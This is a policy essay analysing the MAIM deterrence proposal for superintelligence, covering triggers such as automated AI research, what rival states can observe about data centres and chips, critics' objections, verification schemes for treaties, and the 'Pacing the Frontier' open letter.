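Steps 1 to 3 are partly a forecast. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney summarises the proposal as a prediction that great powers will fear for their survival and use force to stop a rival's race. The rest is advice on making that situation less dangerous. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) recommend that governments discuss their red lines with each other, set out which attacks would come first, and begin to allow inspections. They also advise against fortifying AI projects so heavily that a rival takes it as preparation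 for a bid.

MAIM threatens sabotage meant to stop a rival from getting what it wants, whereas the tripwire force in Berlin made it likely that an attacker would suffer later. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, since the rival's project is damaged either way.

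The main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", defined as fully autonomous AI research and development. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, Hendrycks gave the example of thousands of AI systems doing all the research. He thought a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it.

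It may be hard to tell when AI research has become "fully" automated. Although people either take part or they don't, they may withdraw gradually, approving fewer and fewer decisions. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code. Even METR, working inside the company by invitation, could not establish whether AI progress there had doubled. A foreign spy would have worse access but perhaps an easier question to answer, because stolen documents might plainly describe large numbers of AI researchers working unsupervised.

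### What a rival can observe

Large data centres are the easiest part of AI to watch. Their size and heat make them hard to hide underground, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, and they contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware from a fragile supply chain. A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to hide a large training run. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a developer would need about 32,000 of them to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in three months. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes.

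A country would struggle to hide the largest AI projects from satellites and from anyone tracking chip sales. Critics who say that AI gives observers nothing to count are therefore wrong about these projects, at least for now.

The evidence gets weaker as methods improve. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the developer can produce the same ability with about 5,400 chips after one year and 900 after two. Nine hundred chips draw little more than a megawatt and would fit in an ordinary industrial building. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, which gives more groups a reason to acquire it. Governments that watch large data centres may therefore see who is building the most advanced system but miss those who are catching up with last year's.

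Observers cannot tell from a data center's size what it is being used for, because the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run thousands of AI agents doing research. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Analysts could also make the opposite mistake and miss a powerful new model design. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less than its American counterparts, partly because of better algorithms.

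Staff changes are partly observable. A government can notice that well-known researchers have stopped publishing or moved to a secret project, but it would have to guess why. Model behaviour is easy to study after a public release but nearly invisible before it, and an AI that can do research would first be used inside the company that built it.

### The critics' case

The most common criticism is that MAIM has no clear trigger. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has one, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, expects superintelligence to come from many small steps and to arrive unevenly across fields. There would then be no obvious moment to attack. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point also says that one limit of the nuclear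 analogy is that the threshold is hard to observe.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that a rival could advance by "salami slicing", with each step too small to justify an attack. Schelling illustrated this tactic with a child who is told not to go in the water and wades in little by little. A developer could do this unintentionally, because training a model to write better software for customers also makes it better at AI research. Users can then extend the model's abilities after training in ways its developer did not foresee.

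MIRI also thinks the trigger comes too late, because very little time may be left once AI systems can do all the research. David Abecassis, another critic, suggested that a recursion could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time. Even months could leave little time, though, because models' scores lag behind the research that produced them. A government that relied on published results might learn of the recursion when much of it was over, so it would need a source inside the project to find out earlier.

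A government that doubts it will get a warning in time has a reason to attack on weak evidence. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack first and so wants to attack sooner. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." In a hypothetical example, a rival has a 5 percent chance of starting a recursion in any given year. Spies would detect a real one 90 percent of the time and mistakenly report one in 10 percent of the years without one. Each report would then have only a 32 percent chance of being correct. A government that attacked on every report would have a 39 percent chance of attacking by mistake at least once within five years.

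If the government waits for a second, independent source that is just as accurate, two matching reports are right 81 percent of the time. But it also misses more real cases, because only 81 percent of them would be detected by both sources. The need for independence is a good argument for inspections, because spies who all rely on the same leaked document are not independent sources.

Some critics doubt that sabotage would work. MIRI notes that developers keep earlier copies of a model and can return to one if someone corrupts training. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. The MIRI essay also reports that its writer had not yet seen sabotage halt AI development in exercises where people played out a race between the United States and China. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds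 of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The threat of a mere delay may not deter a government that thinks world power is at stake, so the attacker might have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which would raise the risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. A rival that expects attacks has to spend money and time on protection, and may avoid the research methods most likely to provoke them. This claim is weaker than the original one, that states deter such a project altogether, but it is easier to believe.

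They also argue that most of the complaints are about the race itself. Governments would spy on each other and prepare attacks with or without MAIM, and poor information would make those attacks more likely to be mistakes. This is a fair defence of their advice on inspections and communication, but it is less convincing for the threats, because a government that announces it will attack under certain conditions may feel obliged to do so when it would otherwise have waited. Lonergan (2025) is more dismissive, citing MAIM in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* as an example of the hype about AI and deterrence.

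### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Laws that use imprecise words like "reasonable" also restrain people. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to attack at "AGI" would be too vague, since people disagree about what counts as AGI and whether it already exists. But they argue that governments could start with a rough line and clarify it in regular talks. If the talks failed, the first small attacks would show that a rival had gone too far.

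The cyberattack example partly supports this, because a government can leave its response uncertain and still deter an opponent. But when hackers shut down an electricity grid, millions of people know within minutes, even if they don't know who did it. Under MAIM, states are uncertain whether the triggering event has happened at all. An opponent can stay well away from a threshold it can roughly locate, but an AI developer may not know how close its next model will come to one.

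The comparison with law has a similar weakness. "Reasonable" works as a legal standard because a court can order both sides to produce evidence and then decide between them. Two rival governments have no such court, and each would interpret the evidence to suit itself. Still, the comparison shows that critics ask too much if they demand an exact number, since the test-ban treaty had one and its parties argued for years about who had exceeded it.

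Early attacks are also a poor way to communicate. A company whose training run fails might blame its own engineers. If it suspects sabotage, it still has to work out which of its activities prompted the attack.

Mazarr offers a strategy that needs no trigger. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also try to keep up with the other in AI, protect its infrastructure and prepare society for AI-related dangers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over restricting the pace of AI. Having no trigger avoids wars over ambiguous evidence. But Mazarr's measures include hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would remove the evidence that a future treaty would most need. MAIM's supporters instead want AI projects left visible and open to attack.

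### Treaties with a trigger

A treaty could tie the response to an agreed event, so that neither side had to guess what would trigger it. How much enforcement the treaty needs depends on what the two countries want. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. Some earlier writers it cites argued that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers a joint pause but fears that the other will cheat. Others treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state gains by racing whatever the other does.

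Suppose a state values a joint pause at 10, a joint race at 2, and pausing while its rival races at 0. If racing alone is worth 8, the state should pause whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to pause. Good verification may then be enough to sustain a joint pause. If racing alone is worth 15, the state gains 5 by cheating on a rival that pauses, so a treaty also needs a penalty greater than 5. If inspectors would catch only half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 10.

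The harshest proposal of this kind predates MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called in *TIME* for an international moratorium on frontier AI and said that its members should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In a later analysis, MIRI also focuses on hardware and suggests drawing lines at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing in data centres, long before anyone has an automated researcher. Such a line would also restrict much harmless AI, and MIRI accepts the loss of some benefits.

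Verification could begin with a register of large data centres and their chips. Hendrycks and Khoja mention ways to confirm where chips are and inspections that use AI. If inspectors know how many chips a site has and how long they ran, they can work out the largest training run the site could have completed, without reading the company's code. The 32,000 chips in the earlier example could do about 10²⁶ operations in three months, so a country that declared a run a tenth that size would have to account for the rest of the chips' time.

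The Global Call's organisers want an independent body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance, and national regulators to license advanced systems. Chips are in some ways easier to track than plutonium, since only a few companies can make the best ones and nobody can melt them down and divide them. Unlike plutonium, though, a given quantity of chips becomes six times as useful each year.

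### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. On 28 July, employees of several companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that they wanted the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including Pachocki and Amodei.

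The letter is a request for a way to slow AI development, and it does not specify when development should slow. According to Fortune (2026), the aim is to be able to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Karnofsky doubted that Anthropic should pause alone partly because its rivals would carry on, and this aim addresses that concern.

OpenAI came closer to naming a trigger. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes its statement that AI may at some point speed up frontier development so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement," but OpenAI didn't specify a rate. Anthropic set its own threshold at a doubling, and the dispute over that number in the autumn suggests that a shared one would be hard to apply.

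The table compares the proposals on the four conditions.

| Proposal | Visible | Known in advance | Hard to evade | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing and Global Call lines | Some uses and behaviours, few capabilities | In broad terms | Depends on the final wording | No agreed response |
| MAIM, triggered by automated research | Only with good spies or inspectors | In outline | No, because a rival can advance in small steps | Sabotage, which may only cause delay |
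| Limits on chips and large data centres | Mostly | Yes, if the treaty states a number | For now, but less so each year | Depends on members' willingness to use penalties or force |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | This is what the tools are for | No trigger yet | Less room to evade if every company has the same rules | No response yet |

Limits on chips and data centres best meet the first two conditions, so a government that wanted an agreement soon would have good reason to start with them and revise them often. These limits restrict the means of building AI, though, and are only loosely connected to any particular danger. MAIM's trigger is closer to what governments fear, but it is much harder to detect.

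Inspectors could narrow that gap only by looking at how a company uses its own models. METR did this at Anthropic, which then redacted much of the evidence to avoid helping rival developers. Governments would have the same worry about foreign inspectors, with more at stake. Arnold points out that spying on a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing the secrets behind it, and an inspector who could confirm that AI was doing all the research would probably also learn how it was doing so.
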